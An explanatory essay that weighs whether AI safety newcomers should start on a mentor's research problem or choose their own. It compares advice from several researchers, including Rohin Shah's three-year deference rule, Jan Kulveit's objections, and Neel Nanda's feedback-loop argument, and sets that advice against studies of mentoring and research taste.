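# Should AI safety newcomers work on a mentor's problem before choosing their own?

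## What does the advice say, and who gives it?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of its technical work is called AI alignment, which means getting such systems to pursue the goals people intend. Many newcomers have a degree or a few years of engineering experience but little practice at research, and they soon need a problem to work on.

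Newcomers commonly get a research problem in one of three ways. They can take one from a mentor, meaning an experienced researcher who gives repeated feedback on the project, such as a PhD advisor or supervisor. They can work alone on a topic that someone senior suggested, perhaps in a short conversation or on a public list of open problems. Or they can pick a problem independently.

Several experienced researchers advise people to begin with a mentor's problem and choose their own as their judgement improves. The best-known is Rohin Shah, who did a PhD at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley and was head of safety and alignment for artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind when Robert Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025. The advice goes back to his *FAQ* (Shah, 2021), a set of answers to career questions from alignment researchers that first appeared on 4 January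 2021.

### Research leads and research contributors

Shah sorts research jobs by how a person adds value. A research lead adds value mainly by choosing and leading good projects, and a research contributor mainly by carrying out projects quickly and well. Charlie Rogers-Smith repeated this scheme almost word for word in the 2022 guide *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, which warns that the two activities never separate fully, because leads still have to carry out projects and contributors still have to decide what to try next when an experiment fails. At the time, DeepMind gave the two roles different job titles and required a PhD for Research Scientists but not for Research Engineers, while other companies gave everyone the same title. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours makes the same distinction in its *AI safety technical research career review*, and adds managing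 a team to the lead's duties.

Leads most need research taste, the judgement that guides open-ended research decisions, including which problem to work on. Rogers-Smith, in a draft of *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, defined it more narrowly as the ability to judge whether a research question is worth pursuing. According to the guide, a contributor to experimental work can get by with moderate taste, but a lead needs strong taste. A lead in theoretical work needs even more, because it can take a long time to learn whether a decision was a good one.

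This is why the advice matters most to people who want to become leads. A contributor who never learns to choose problems can still have a fine career, since somebody else does the choosing. A would-be lead who follows the advice starts by letting someone else choose, even though the job they are training for consists largely of choosing problems. Whether that is sensible depends on how research taste develops, which is generally thought to be slow. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Adam Gleave writes that it typically takes around five years to gain a lead's skills and experience. Gleave, who borrows the term "research lead" from Shah, adds that trying to be an "ideas person" in a highly technical field rarely works, and that people first need hands-on experience with a variety of projects.

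Demand for the two roles changes over time. According to Wiblin's summary of the 2025 interview, Shah thinks the need for software engineering has grown relative to machine learning research, though taste still matters.

### Shah's rule

The *FAQ*'s main advice on selecting research projects is that "when you're junior you should generally defer to your advisor," a line Shah later quoted in a forum discussion. It adds that conviction should grow with time. Shah gives this advice because he has very rarely seen a first-year's research intuitions beat a professor's, though he has seen it more often with students in their fourth year and above.

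Shah asks junior people to defer when they pick a project, which means acting on someone else's judgement instead of their own. He does not ask them to believe whatever senior people believe. The same *FAQ* discusses the old argument over whether to trust an aggregate of experts or to form an inside view, which is a person's own detailed model of a question. Shah takes no side on which method gets more answers right. He thinks the argument is mostly irrelevant to researchers, because anyone who wants to add to human knowledge will eventually need a detailed inside view. He also thinks that many students stay too deferential throughout their PhDs.

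Shah gave the shortest version of the rule in the forum discussion. A commenter recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, told beginners to trust their intuitions, because good intuitions deserve trust and people with bad ones will not become good researchers anyway. Shah replied that one can always defer to experts, always trust one's intuitions, or "defer to experts for ~3 years, then trust your intuitions". He recommends the third policy and thinks Hinton was wrong to give beginners that advice.

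The three-year figure fits the contrast between first-year and fourth-year students and shows that the rule counts years of a PhD. Someone who enters the field through a ten-week fellowship, or after a decade of engineering, cannot directly tell when their own three years are up.

Shah guesses that more than 95% of incoming PhD students in AI at Berkeley, a very selective programme, have bad project ideas. He predicts that, if surveyed after finishing, over 80% would call their first ideas significantly worse than their later ones. The commenter who had brought up Hinton asked how the 95% would change if better students counted for more. Shah answered that, weighted by how good the students were after graduating, it would still be above half and probably above 80%, but that he had too little data to be sure. These figures are one experienced person's impressions, and the survey is hypothetical,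 but Shah also gives an explanation that readers can check against their own experience. He thinks junior people's ideas go wrong because they don't know the existing work, have misunderstood what the field is trying to achieve, or lack the intuitions that come from hands-on experiments, and that clever armchair reasoning makes up for little of this.

Shah thinks the advice applies at least to technical AI safety, and he would be surprised if it didn't apply more widely. He agrees with Jan Kulveit, a researcher who disputes much of the advice, that it suits PhD students in an established field like machine learning particularly well. Shah doesn't apply it to questions that have no relevant experts, since there is nobody to defer to.

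The most important limit on this advice concerns feedback, because it separates two of the newcomer's three options. In an example in the *FAQ*, a newcomer called Bob asks an expert called Alice what to work on, thinks her answer through, and reasonably chooses something else. When a reader asked how that could fit with deferring to one's advisor, Shah answered that the difference is the amount of feedback. Alice has about five minutes for Bob, whereas the advice to defer assumes senior people who together spend at least several hours on the newcomer's work. Shah said he would disagree with anyone who told newcomers to get an idea from a senior person and then work on it without that person's feedback.

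So a topic does not deserve more trust just because of who suggested it. Shah recommends choosing a problem that comes with a mentor. Gleave says most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week, and that comments on a document every three months will probably not be enough.

### Who else gives this advice

Toby Shevlane, writing near the end of a PhD in AI governance and after two and a half years at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is blunter than Shah. He tells newcomers that 80 to 100% of their project ideas are bad in the early stage of a research career. By a project idea he means a topic together with a first framing of the problem and some notion of what arguments or results might come out.

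Shevlane calls his remedy the "lean startup" approach. A young researcher should act like a founder who expects the first product idea to fail, shows people rough versions, and changes course quickly when they are not interested. Ideally, someone senior would tell the newcomer what to work on, but Shevlane thinks this seldom happens, because it takes time and senior people do not want to hand their best ideas to someone who may execute them badly. He suggests instead writing down at least ten ideas and asking a more senior person to rank the best few. Ranking makes that person compare the ideas, which tells the newcomer more than the polite interest they would get by pushing a single one. He also considers an experienced researcher's willingness to supervise a particular project a very strong reason to do it.

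Shevlane illustrates his advice with stories from his own career. He once dropped what he was meant to be doing and spent a day collecting AI researchers' hostile tweets about OpenAI's announcement of its language model GPT-2. Colleagues were more excited than he expected, and the subject became a case study in his PhD. His most successful paper began as a remark in a meeting that two senior people found interesting. But a later idea got a lukewarm response, and he wrote the paper anyway. People warmed to it once they saw a draft. He attributes this to knowing more by then, which gave him some right to back his own ideas. These are a few stories from one person who did well, and Shevlane is unsure how far his advice applies outside AI governance. Shah, who works on the technical side, thought it applied there too.

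The ten-idea list differs from Shah's rule in that the newcomer still generates the ideas and the senior person only selects among them. The newcomer therefore gets some practice at choosing, and the mentor does far less work than if they had to supply a problem.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, bases his advice on a shortage of mentors. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), he describes alignment as "mentorship-constrained" and tells people with little research experience that their main priority should be finding the best mentor possible, for instance in a professor's lab or through an internship at an AI company. He says that mentor may well work outside alignment, since most of the best researchers do. He acknowledges that people occasionally do great work without a mentor, and advises anyone who wants to try to pick a type of research with fast feedback.

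Ngo agrees with Shah only partly. He advises newcomers on whom to work with but leaves open who should pick the problem. For AI governance research, he instead advises picking one relevant topic and trying to become an expert on it. He lists about two dozen topics that lack a world expert, and thinks it very plausible that a beginner could advance the frontier on one of them within six months. A newcomer who does this without a supervisor is working alone on a suggested topic, which Shah warns against in technical work. This is also hard to reconcile with the advice of Shevlane, who wrote from inside AI governance and wanted senior people's reactions at every step.

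Rogers-Smith and Gleave give advice closer to Shah's. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* tells aspiring researchers to find someone who supervises well and has time, often not the most famous professor, and to work on a topic that the supervisor finds interesting. Rogers-Smith thinks pursuing one's own ideas at that stage is risky and usually means getting little mentorship. Gleave thinks it is fine to work on other people's ideas at the start of a PhD, while keeping a list of one's own and writing up the best as short proposals. After the first year or two, sooner than Shah's three years, Gleave thinks the student should switch to working more on their own ideas.

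These four writers agree, but they belong to one circle of people who talk to each other, so their opinions are not independent. Rogers-Smith copied freely from Shah and Gleave, and Shah, Gleave and Ngo all commented on his guide before it came out.

### Three different claims

"Start with a mentor's problem" can mean that doing so teaches research faster, that it leads to more useful research now, or that it is good for the newcomer's career. People who give the advice don't keep these claims separate, though a project can do well by one measure and badly by another.

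The claim about learning has the most support. Ngo says directly that the mentor is there to help the newcomer gain research skills, and this is the main argument in Gleave and Rogers-Smith. Shah holds a version of it too. In a 2022 forum discussion, *What's the causal effect of a PhD?*, he estimated a roughly 95% chance that a PhD at Berkeley improves a new graduate's taste at least somewhat. But he didn't attribute this entirely to the advisor. He pointed out that students also get feedback from one another, try many ideas quickly, and learn from the consequences of their choices. A newcomer whose mentor makes every choice would miss that last kind of learning.

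Shah's rule depends on the claim about usefulness. When he says that a first-year's intuitions rarely beat a professor's, he is comparing how good the chosen projects are, and he expects few graduates to say they would have had more impact by ignoring their advisor in the first year. Shevlane agrees, arguing that beginners do not yet know what is impactful. Rogers-Smith drops this claim for a newcomer's early projects and tells people not to worry about whether the work helps with alignment. Gleave also accepts early projects unrelated to safety. Ngo, by contrast, wants a mentor who would be excited to supervise something relevant to alignment, because PhDs are long and he thinks advanced AI may arrive soon.

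Shevlane is the most open about careers. Much of his advice is about getting busy people to read one's work, and he says that the paper senior colleagues liked was great for his career. Rogers-Smith says that publications and reference letters largely decide who gets into a machine learning PhD, and that a newcomer is more likely to get both with a supervisor who cares about the project. Shah doesn't use this argument when he defends his rule in the forum discussion.

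Shevlane suggests that juniors take on important drudgery. He did about 40 interviews with AI researchers during his PhD, and people came to see him as an expert on certain topics as a result. That reputation is good for a career, and the interviews may be useful to the field, but it is unclear how much the later ones teach anyone about choosing their next problem.

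## Why might a mentor's problem teach more?

### What beginners lack

Working on a mentor's problem helps with all three gaps that Shah blames for bad first ideas, though with some much more than others. Ignorance of existing work is the easiest to fix. A newcomer working alone can spend two months on a question and then find a paper that had already answered it. A mentor who knows the topic will often recognize within minutes that the work has been done, and will rarely hand out a problem that someone has already solved.

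A mistaken idea of the goal is harder to correct. A mentor presumably has some account of how solving the problem would make AI safer, but a newcomer can finish the project without absorbing it. Shah's history suggests this. He learned to do research from practice and from his advisors, but he formed his overall view of AI risk during months of reading, thinking and talking with other junior students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He thinks his safety projects from that period were mostly irrelevant to that view. He argues that work on one topic gives a person a detailed view of that topic, and that nobody can run experiments on the risk from advanced AI as a whole. But the researcher he was talking to got clearer views by spending time in the field, so this probably varies between people.

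Newcomers can develop intuition about experiments only by doing them, and almost any project will help with this. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah, known for studying the inner workings of neural networks, warns against trying to pick the perfect problem before doing hands-on work. He suggests helping with someone else's project, which teaches a lot without a long commitment to the topic and should be less stressful because somebody else leads. But he also accepts short projects of one's own for gaining the same experience.

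### Alice and Bob

Shah's example of Alice and Bob also shows what can go wrong when a newcomer takes only a topic from an expert. Alice answers Bob's question with "probably robustness of neural networks". Robustness here means that a network keeps behaving properly when its inputs are unusual or designed to fool it.

Alice's one-word answer, "robustness", summarizes a detailed picture of how AI could go wrong and which solutions might help. If Bob starts a robustness project the next day, he will probably improve a different kind of robustness from the one she had in mind, because he doesn't know the considerations behind her answer. Shah puts Bob's chance of making valuable progress at perhaps 1%.

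Shah would rather Bob first worked out how better robustness would actually reduce the risk from AI. Bob might conclude that he prefers impact regularisation, which means penalising an AI system for having large effects on its surroundings. Since he understands why that topic matters, Shah gives him perhaps a 50% chance of valuable progress on it. Robustness is then the better choice only if

0.01 × (value of progress on robustness) > 0.5 × (value of progress on impact regularisation),

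which requires progress on robustness to be more than 50 times as valuable. Shah thinks it probably isn't. Bob can therefore believe that Alice is more likely to be right about which topic matters most, and still do better by working on the other one. Shah's advice is to use senior researchers as "a tool for deciding what to think about".

The argument so far favors choosing one's own problem, but Shah later said he should add a third option to the *FAQ*, in which Bob carries out Alice's research agenda with Alice as his mentor. He thinks this would probably be more directly useful than the other two.

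Suppose, using invented numbers, that progress on robustness is worth 2 and progress on impact regularisation is worth 1. Alone, Bob has a 1% chance of making progress on robustness and a 50% chance on impact regularisation, so their expected values are 0.02 and 0.5. If Alice mentors him on robustness, his chance rises to 30% and the expected value to 0.6. The topic and the expert are the same with or without her mentoring, so all of the improvement comes from the time she spends with him. If she is so busy that his chance only reaches 20%, the expected value falls to 0.4 and he should go back to impact regularisation.

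This argument is about producing useful research and doesn't show how fast Bob learns. He could produce something valuable for Alice while she makes every important decision. He could also skip the months of thinking that Shah wanted from him, since with a mentor he can manage without a detailed inside view of his own. Shah agrees that people without an inside view do good work on projects whose mentors have one, but he couldn't immediately think of anyone who had done great independent safety research without one.

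### Fast skills before slow ones

Neel Nanda, who runs a Google DeepMind team that studies what happens inside AI models, makes the fullest argument about learning. He had supervised more than 20 papers by the time he published his advice to newcomers in 2025. Nanda uses the term "research taste" more broadly than Olah, who mainly means the choice of problem. For Nanda, it also includes deciding whether an odd result deserves a week's work, or which experiment would convince a sceptic.

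Nanda groups research skills by how long it takes to learn whether a decision was a good one. Someone who writes and runs an experiment often finds out within minutes or hours whether it worked. Feedback on understanding the field's concepts and writing up results takes days. It takes weeks to learn whether one prioritized the right experiment or should have dropped a direction sooner, and it can take months to learn whether a research idea was good.

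People learn fastest where they get the most feedback, so Nanda tells newcomers to begin with skills that get quick feedback and add the slower ones gradually. But every project begins with choosing a problem, which is the slowest skill. He suggests that newcomers "cheat" by getting a problem from a mentor or making an incremental extension to an existing paper. The second option needs no mentor, so this part of his argument supports borrowing a problem more than it supports getting one from a mentor in particular.

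The order also matters because a beginner's failures are hard to interpret. When a self-chosen project produces nothing, the idea may have been bad, but the code may also have had a bug, the experiment may have been poorly designed, or the beginner may have given up too early. Someone who can't yet rule out those other causes learns little about their taste in problems from the failure. If a mentor thinks the problem is promising, a failure is more likely to come from the execution, which is what the newcomer is trying to improve at that stage.

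### Practising taste on someone else's problem

Nanda wants newcomers to start developing taste before they choose their own problems. He compares building intuition to training a neural network, which starts out poor and needs a lot of varied data. In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer, so the network can be corrected every time. In reinforcement learning, the reward may come long after the system acts, and training has to determine which of its many actions earned it. Nanda likens a mentor's answers to supervised data and solo research to slow reinforcement learning. The opening post of *What's the causal effect of a PhD?* similarly gives "hundreds of labelled good research decisions" as a main reason for being in graduate school.

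In Nanda's method for learning from a mentor, the newcomer writes down their questions before a meeting and predicts how the mentor will answer each one. They then ask the questions and find out why any answers differed from their predictions. The mentor may know a fact that the newcomer doesn't, or may be applying a rule of thumb that the mentor has never put into words. Finally, the newcomer repeats the mentor's reasoning in their own words and asks what is missing. Nanda calls this paraphrasing one of his most effective ways of learning from people, and it also catches misunderstandings before they waste a week's work.

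All this can be done on a problem that somebody else chose, because a project still involves many decisions after the problem is chosen. Working on a mentor's problem gives less practice in choosing problems, but Olah's exercises help with that. In one, the newcomer lists research ideas, a mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and the two discuss the ideas on which they still disagree after some reflection. Nanda recommends a similar exercise with at least 20 ideas, in which newcomers write down their own scores before seeing the mentor's. Olah reasons that researchers who test ideas by carrying them out get feedback on only a few a year. A mentor's ratings are worse feedback, but he thinks such exercises can provide orders of magnitude more of it.

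A hypothetical newcomer who makes five predictions a week on a mentor's project for ten weeks gets 50 comparisons, plus 20 more from a list of 20 ideas. Another who spends those ten weeks on their own problem gets one verdict on whether it was a good choice. These counts somewhat overstate the mentored newcomer's advantage, because most of the 50 comparisons concern small decisions and the independent newcomer also learns from every experiment. Still, the mentored newcomer gets 20 rough answers about which ideas are worth pursuing, while the independent newcomer gets one better answer.

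It is less clear that a newcomer needs to work on the mentor's problem to get any of this. Someone who chose their own project and met a mentor every week could make the same predictions and have the same list rated. But a mentor has thought about their own problem for longer, probably gives better answers about it, and has more reason to keep coming to the meetings.

Students may develop less taste by bending their own interests into something an advisor will accept than by fully pursuing either their own interests or the advisor's. Olah sometimes talks to PhD students who do this. He thinks it produces ideas optimised for compromise and deprives the student of a chance to build taste. He advises them to move somewhere that shares their interests, or to adopt the group's interests for a while and try to choose well within them.

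A mentor who screens out every bad idea also prevents failures that a newcomer could learn from. Nanda finds that novices usually become confident in their ideas well before the ideas are any good, and that seeing a few exciting ones fail tends to help. He considers it a good learning experience for them to pursue an idea they feel sure about and be proved wrong once or twice.

### How good is the mentor's taste?

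Predicting a mentor's answers trains a newcomer to agree with that mentor, which develops good taste only if the mentor has it. In Nanda's analogy, a network trained on wrong labels gives wrong answers. Suppose a mentor is right 70% of the time, so the mentor's answer is wrong in 15 of the 50 comparisons. If those mistakes are scattered, the newcomer can still learn the general pattern from the other 35. If they all come from one bias, such as a fondness for complicated methods, the newcomer learns the bias too, and more comparisons reinforce it.

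Some evidence suggests that experts are poor at judging research ideas in advance. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of ideas from published papers to 25 experts in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and asked which idea in each pair would score higher on a set of benchmarks. Five experts judged each pair, and their majority vote was right for 48.9% of the 45 pairs, slightly worse than chance. The best expert on each topic, picked afterwards on the same pairs, reached 60%.

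The experts hardly shared a taste either. Individuals sided with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people tossing coins. On questions like these, a newcomer who learned to predict one expert would have learned a taste fairly specific to that expert.

But a panel with a true accuracy of 55% would score that badly on 45 pairs about a quarter of the time. The test was also harder than what most mentors face. Each expert spent around nine minutes on a pair, and both ideas had already made it into a published paper, so most of the hopeless ones were gone. Much of a mentor's value to a beginner lies in catching those. Someone can also predict which method will win on a benchmark without knowing whether the question was worth asking, which matters more in safety research.

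Reviewers also score research ideas differently once someone has carried them out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from human experts and some from a language model. Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones between the proposal and the finished project, enough to erase the model's initial lead. A mentor who rates a proposed idea from 1 to 10 is likewise judging it before the work is done.

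Some researchers go further and think listening to mentors hurt them. Christian Szegedy, a machine learning researcher, told Olah that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that most of his best work was on ideas everybody at first called useless or uninteresting. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice. He suspects many PhD students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start, while others would thrive.

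No experiment has settled whether mentors improve taste overall. The opening post of *What's the causal effect of a PhD?* proposed randomising people who were undecided about graduate school, though it called the idea slow and daft. It put the chance that a PhD improves taste at about 70% if the advisor has good taste and enough time, and at about 20% if nothing is known about the advisor. Those guesses imply that fewer than three advisors in ten have both good taste and enough time. Shah was far more optimistic, at least about Berkeley.

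A newcomer can depend less on one mentor by practising on questions that results can settle. Nanda suggests reading a paper's introduction, predicting its methods and findings, and then reading on to check. When other people try an idea the newcomer has also had, Olah recommends comparing the outcome with what the newcomer expected. In a loose parallel, Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 pairs of past research ideas, labelled by actual results rather than by a mentor's opinion. Its accuracy on newer pairs rose from about 52% to 77%. Published papers are a biased sample, though, because failed projects seldom become papers.

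Agreement with a mentor is still useful information, provided the newcomer doesn't treat it as a measure of how good their ideas are. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models anticipate the research a community later does, warns that a high match doesn't by itself imply better research. It used a blinded comparison by experts to learn more about the proposals that didn't match. A newcomer who disagrees with a mentor has no such panel, so asking for the mentor's reasons matters more than counting correct predictions. Olah also suggests interviewing several researchers about how they pick problems, and trying to state the strongest version of a rival group's research taste.

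AI may now be changing the feedback loops. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six AI models propose small experiments based on recent papers and rank them by promise. Other AI agents then attempted all 415, with at most 45 minutes of computing time for each. AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but Kanke found no evidence that a model's top-ranked experiment was better than the one it had written first. If agents can run small experiments this quickly, a newcomer can test far more of their own ideas than Olah's few a year, and has less reason to put off practising choosing problems. This helps only with ideas that a small experiment can test. Finding out whether a whole line of work will make advanced AI safer still takes much longer, and for that a newcomer must at first rely mostly on the judgement of more experienced people.

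## When is it better to choose your own problem?

### Kulveit's objections

Jan Kulveit made the most detailed case against Shah's rule in the comments under Shevlane's post, where Shah replied to him. Kulveit argued that young researchers vary too much for one formula to suit them all. He wrote that many would benefit from hearing that their ideas are bad, but some have great ideas and should pursue them without giving much weight to the taste of most senior researchers.

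Shah replied with his 95% guess about Berkeley's incoming PhD students. Kulveit guessed from his experience that about 20% of the students at ESPR, a selective programme, have generally good ideas while still in high school or their first year of college. He would often rather have them think about how their professors might be confused than teach them to look for someone senior to give them a problem.

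Both figures are impressions, and both put people with good ideas in the minority. Newcomers also have to judge which group they are in, and their confidence is weak evidence. As an invented example, suppose 90% of newcomers with good ideas feel sure of them, as do half of those with bad ideas. If 20% of newcomers have good ideas, a confident newcomer has about a 31% chance of having one. If only 5% do, the chance is about 9%. A 31% chance might be worth taking if a good idea would be very valuable and a bad one would waste only a few weeks, but it is a poor basis for choosing a three-year project.

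Kulveit was also unconvinced by Shah's hypothetical survey of graduates. He argued that even if over 80% of them called their first ideas significantly worse, that wouldn't show they had been right to defer. He thought a more relevant question was whether they wished they had spent more time on problems from senior people and less on their own. Shah agreed that this question was more relevant, but he thought the answers would be hard to interpret. Many students defer too much over a whole PhD and could correctly say so, even if deferring at the start was sensible. He did expect students who slogged through a project they hated to wish they had ignored their advisor. Shah attributed this to motivation rather than impact, but a newcomer who dreads a mentor's problem still has a good reason to look for another one.

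Kulveit also thought the advice suited some fields better than others. He described AI governance, as Allan Dafoe and his colleagues studied it, as a hierarchy of problems from which senior people can hand out pieces. A field that hasn't yet agreed on its main problems and methods is harder to divide up. Researchers in an established field share a sense of what good work looks like, but Kulveit thought this sense can persist after it stops being useful.

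Kulveit's most worrying objection is that years of deference can make students lose interest in good questions. Most people can retrain their intuitions a lot in three years, which is partly the purpose of deferring. But if the only experts available work on a neighbouring subject, a student may swap a good question for a more conventional one that already has supervisors and PhD programmes. His example is quantum computing, whose foundations he thinks physicists could have discovered much sooner. He suspects that for decades, students who were curious about what quantum mechanics means were told this was no topic for a PhD. They learned to enjoy difficult integrals and to regard their old question as foolish, and by their fourth year many would have endorsed the change. If so, a survey of graduates wouldn't show whose taste had improved and who had just absorbed their department's taste.

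Shah called the quantum story a just-so story, though he admitted he knew little about the history. He agreed that replacing a good question this way would be bad, and that it sometimes happens because people pick up the surrounding culture and forget what they cared about. He would still bet strongly against any particular junior researcher's intuition, so he thinks the advice does more good than harm.

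Kulveit and Shah also disagreed about examples. Kulveit believed the best early work in AI safety came from curiosity and reasoning from first principles, with little regard for authority. His examples were the "mesa-optimizers" paper, which analyses how training could produce an AI system that pursues a goal of its own, and several posts by John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. Shah thought the paper fitted Shevlane's advice well, because its junior authors had talked a lot with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and elsewhere while writing it. Those conversations show that they had plenty of feedback, but not who chose the problem. The paper may therefore support both Kulveit's view on choosing a problem and Shah's view on getting feedback.

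Shah didn't know Wentworth's history, but agreed that he would be a good counterexample if he had been a junior researcher at the time. Wentworth describes that history in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things, and got his first research grant in late 2019. He never went to graduate school, but his undergraduate courses looked "an awful lot like a PhD program", and he was researching related problems before he quit his job. He was new to the field but had a strong technical background, so his success is weak evidence about what a typical first-year student should do.

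### What Hinton advised

The commenter who brought up Geoffrey Hinton was paraphrasing from memory and left out his advice to read first. The interview's listing on DeepLearning.AI's *AI Heroes* page, dated August 2018, quotes Hinton as saying, "Read enough to develop your intuitions, then trust your intuitions." His advice therefore includes some preparation, as Shah's does, although "enough" could mean a few papers or several years, and reading doesn't involve a mentor.

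Hinton did not defer to his own supervisor. In the interview, he says he went to Edinburgh to study under Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had just given up on neural networks and wanted him to work on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. They fought about it often. Hinton kept working on neural networks and eventually got his PhD, but the choice hurt his early career, and he couldn't find a job in Britain. He turned out to be right, as neural networks later became the basis of modern AI.

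The commenter suspected that Hinton had simply been lucky to back neural networks early. Kulveit guessed that Hinton and Shevlane were each advising their younger selves, so each man's advice would suit people who resemble him.

The commenter then made a better argument for Hinton's view, about the field as a whole. People with unusually good early taste may produce most of the revolutionary progress. If so, telling everyone to defer could help most individuals and still hurt the field, because a few future Hintons would defer too. Shah answered that deferring for a few years and then working independently isn't obviously worse even for them. That seems right if their original question survives those years, but Kulveit's quantum example is a reason to doubt that it always does.

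### Problems without an agreed method

Wentworth argues that research on alignment and agency (how things come to pursue goals) is especially well suited to independent work because nobody yet has the right way to think about it, and finding one is part of the job. The field therefore needs people who aren't committed to senior researchers' strategies and can identify the key problems themselves.

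Shah's rule exempts questions that have no relevant experts, so much of the disagreement is about whether alignment has any. Senior alignment researchers know which approaches have failed and why, which can save a newcomer a lot of time, but they don't necessarily know what will work.

Wentworth thinks people who work independently should still read existing work so that they don't repeat failed strategies. His guide is mostly for readers with roughly graduate-level technical skills. He then has them answer two questions: what are the most important problems in alignment, and how do they plan to solve them? He adapted these from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask chemists at Bell Labs why they weren't working on the important problems in their field. According to Wentworth, the most common mistake among people entering the field is failing to work out what the main obstacles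 are or how their work would address them.

Wentworth also says that a self-chosen idea is more likely to be new if it draws on knowledge that other alignment researchers lack. He has drawn on systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics. People who try to go in a new direction often end up in the most obvious one, which many others have already tried. If an idea needs only programming and some machine learning, someone has probably had it already. By this test, an experienced biologist has a better case for choosing their own problem than a recent computer science graduate.

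Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt, goes further. He has spent about a decade on what he considers the hard part of alignment, designing an artificial mind that does what humans would want. He thinks it is normal and necessary for everyone to start out deferring to others on many important questions, but that this deference will probably keep them from contributing much. He advises them to find out where they are deferring and gradually investigate those questions themselves. He worries most about background assumptions, because people can leave them unexamined for years and end up with a whole research career built on them.

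His main exercise is a game in which a person proposes a complete design for a safe and useful AI, then tries to find the fundamental reason it can't work. He suggests breaking about five proposals before moving on to other things, and coming back to the game later. A newcomer can do this in days without running experiments, so it is quick practice on very large questions. But unless someone else checks the result, a beginner may reject a good proposal for a bad reason or miss the real flaw.

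Benson-Tilsen still sees a role for mentors, but he tells them to give motivated newcomers firm but very abstract advice, as a climbing coach might suggest trying more varied methods without saying where to put each foot. He acknowledges that the problems he considers most important are hard to explain, so they attract less funding, mentorship and collaboration. He suggests combining them with more conventional work, and doesn't think people should feel bad about deciding against this path. He gives no evidence for his advice and doesn't know whether his own mentoring has succeeded. He also believes that nobody is close to a solution, so he can't point to a success that his method produced.

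Someone can also build an independent view while working on a mentor's problem, as Shah did by reading and thinking for months at CHAI. He also thinks it's reasonable to defer to others when picking a research area and then develop a detailed view of only that area. That is enough to do good work in the area, but not to know whether a different one would have been a better choice.

### Poor mentors and missing mentors

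Shah's rule depends on the mentor having better judgement than the newcomer. Neel Nanda warns that many mentors are not great researchers and may have poor taste, or taste that doesn't suit the newcomer's subfield. He leaves the newcomer to decide what to do about this.

A second mentor may help. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) studied over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry, measuring success by how many PhD students each later supervised. Scientists who had several supervisors did better on this measure than those who had one. Those whose supervisors had very different expertise were more likely to supervise many students, but also more likely to supervise none. Supervising many students is only loosely related to having good taste in problems, so this is weak evidence about how to learn to choose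 them.

Nanda has a plan for newcomers with no mentor, designed around studying the insides of AI models. They spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. They shouldn't worry about originality at this stage, and can use suggested starter projects. If they learn nothing in two hours of work, they try another approach, and after two or three dead ends they can drop the problem. After each project, they spend at least an hour reviewing what went wrong and what they would do differently.

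Later, newcomers move to sprints of one or two weeks and begin choosing projects more carefully. They stop at the end of each sprint unless the project looks truly promising. Nanda thinks pressure to change direction is one of the most valuable things a mentor provides, and stopping by default partly replaces it. It also limits the time lost to a bad choice. Someone who works in two-week sprints for twelve weeks can try six ideas, although two weeks is too short to judge an ambitious one fairly.

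People working alone are also more likely to choose an outdated topic. Nanda often sees newcomers pursue research that the field has moved on from, because old papers don't show that interest has since faded. In 2025 he gave the example of small improvements to sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. An hour talking with someone active in the field could prevent this mistake.

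Independent projects can also help a newcomer find a mentor. Nanda recommends publishing the results, since finished public work is the best evidence a newcomer can show a potential mentor. So a newcomer's own first project may be worth doing even if the idea turns out to be mediocre.

### Scientists who leave their mentor's topics

Large studies of mentoring in other sciences support independence more than Shah's rule might suggest. Shibayama (2019), in *Sustainable development of science and scientists*, studied 162 professors and their 791 PhD students in Japanese life science laboratories. Students with more autonomy performed worse in the short term but better in the long term. Supervisors are hurt by the weaker early performance and usually gain nothing from the later improvement, so they have a reason to give students less autonomy than would be good for them.

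Working on a mentor's problem may therefore produce more useful research now but teach the student less about working independently. The study is observational, and professors may give autonomy to students they consider more able. But if ability were the whole explanation, those students would probably do better in the short term too. Autonomy also covers more than choosing the problem. The later benefit is worth less to someone who, like Richard Ngo, thinks advanced AI may arrive soon.

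*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. The researchers compared mentors whose records and reputations were similar until one of them won a major prize. They assumed that these mentors would attract equally talented students, but that the future prizewinner had some extra skill to pass on. Protégés of future prizewinners were about 2.1 times as likely to win prizes. Protégés also did better when their topics differed from their mentor's and when they wrote a smaller share of their papers with the mentor.

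Good mentors seem to help, and their most successful protégés tend to work on different topics from them. But the matching covered only mentors. Nobody matched protégés who left their mentor's topics with equally able ones who stayed, and more able people may find it easier to leave. The share of papers written with an advisor is an especially poor measure of dependence, because it also depends on how many papers the scientist writes in total. If two scientists each write eight papers with their advisor, and one stops at ten papers in total while the other reaches a hundred, their shares are 80% and 8%, even though they were equally dependent at the start.

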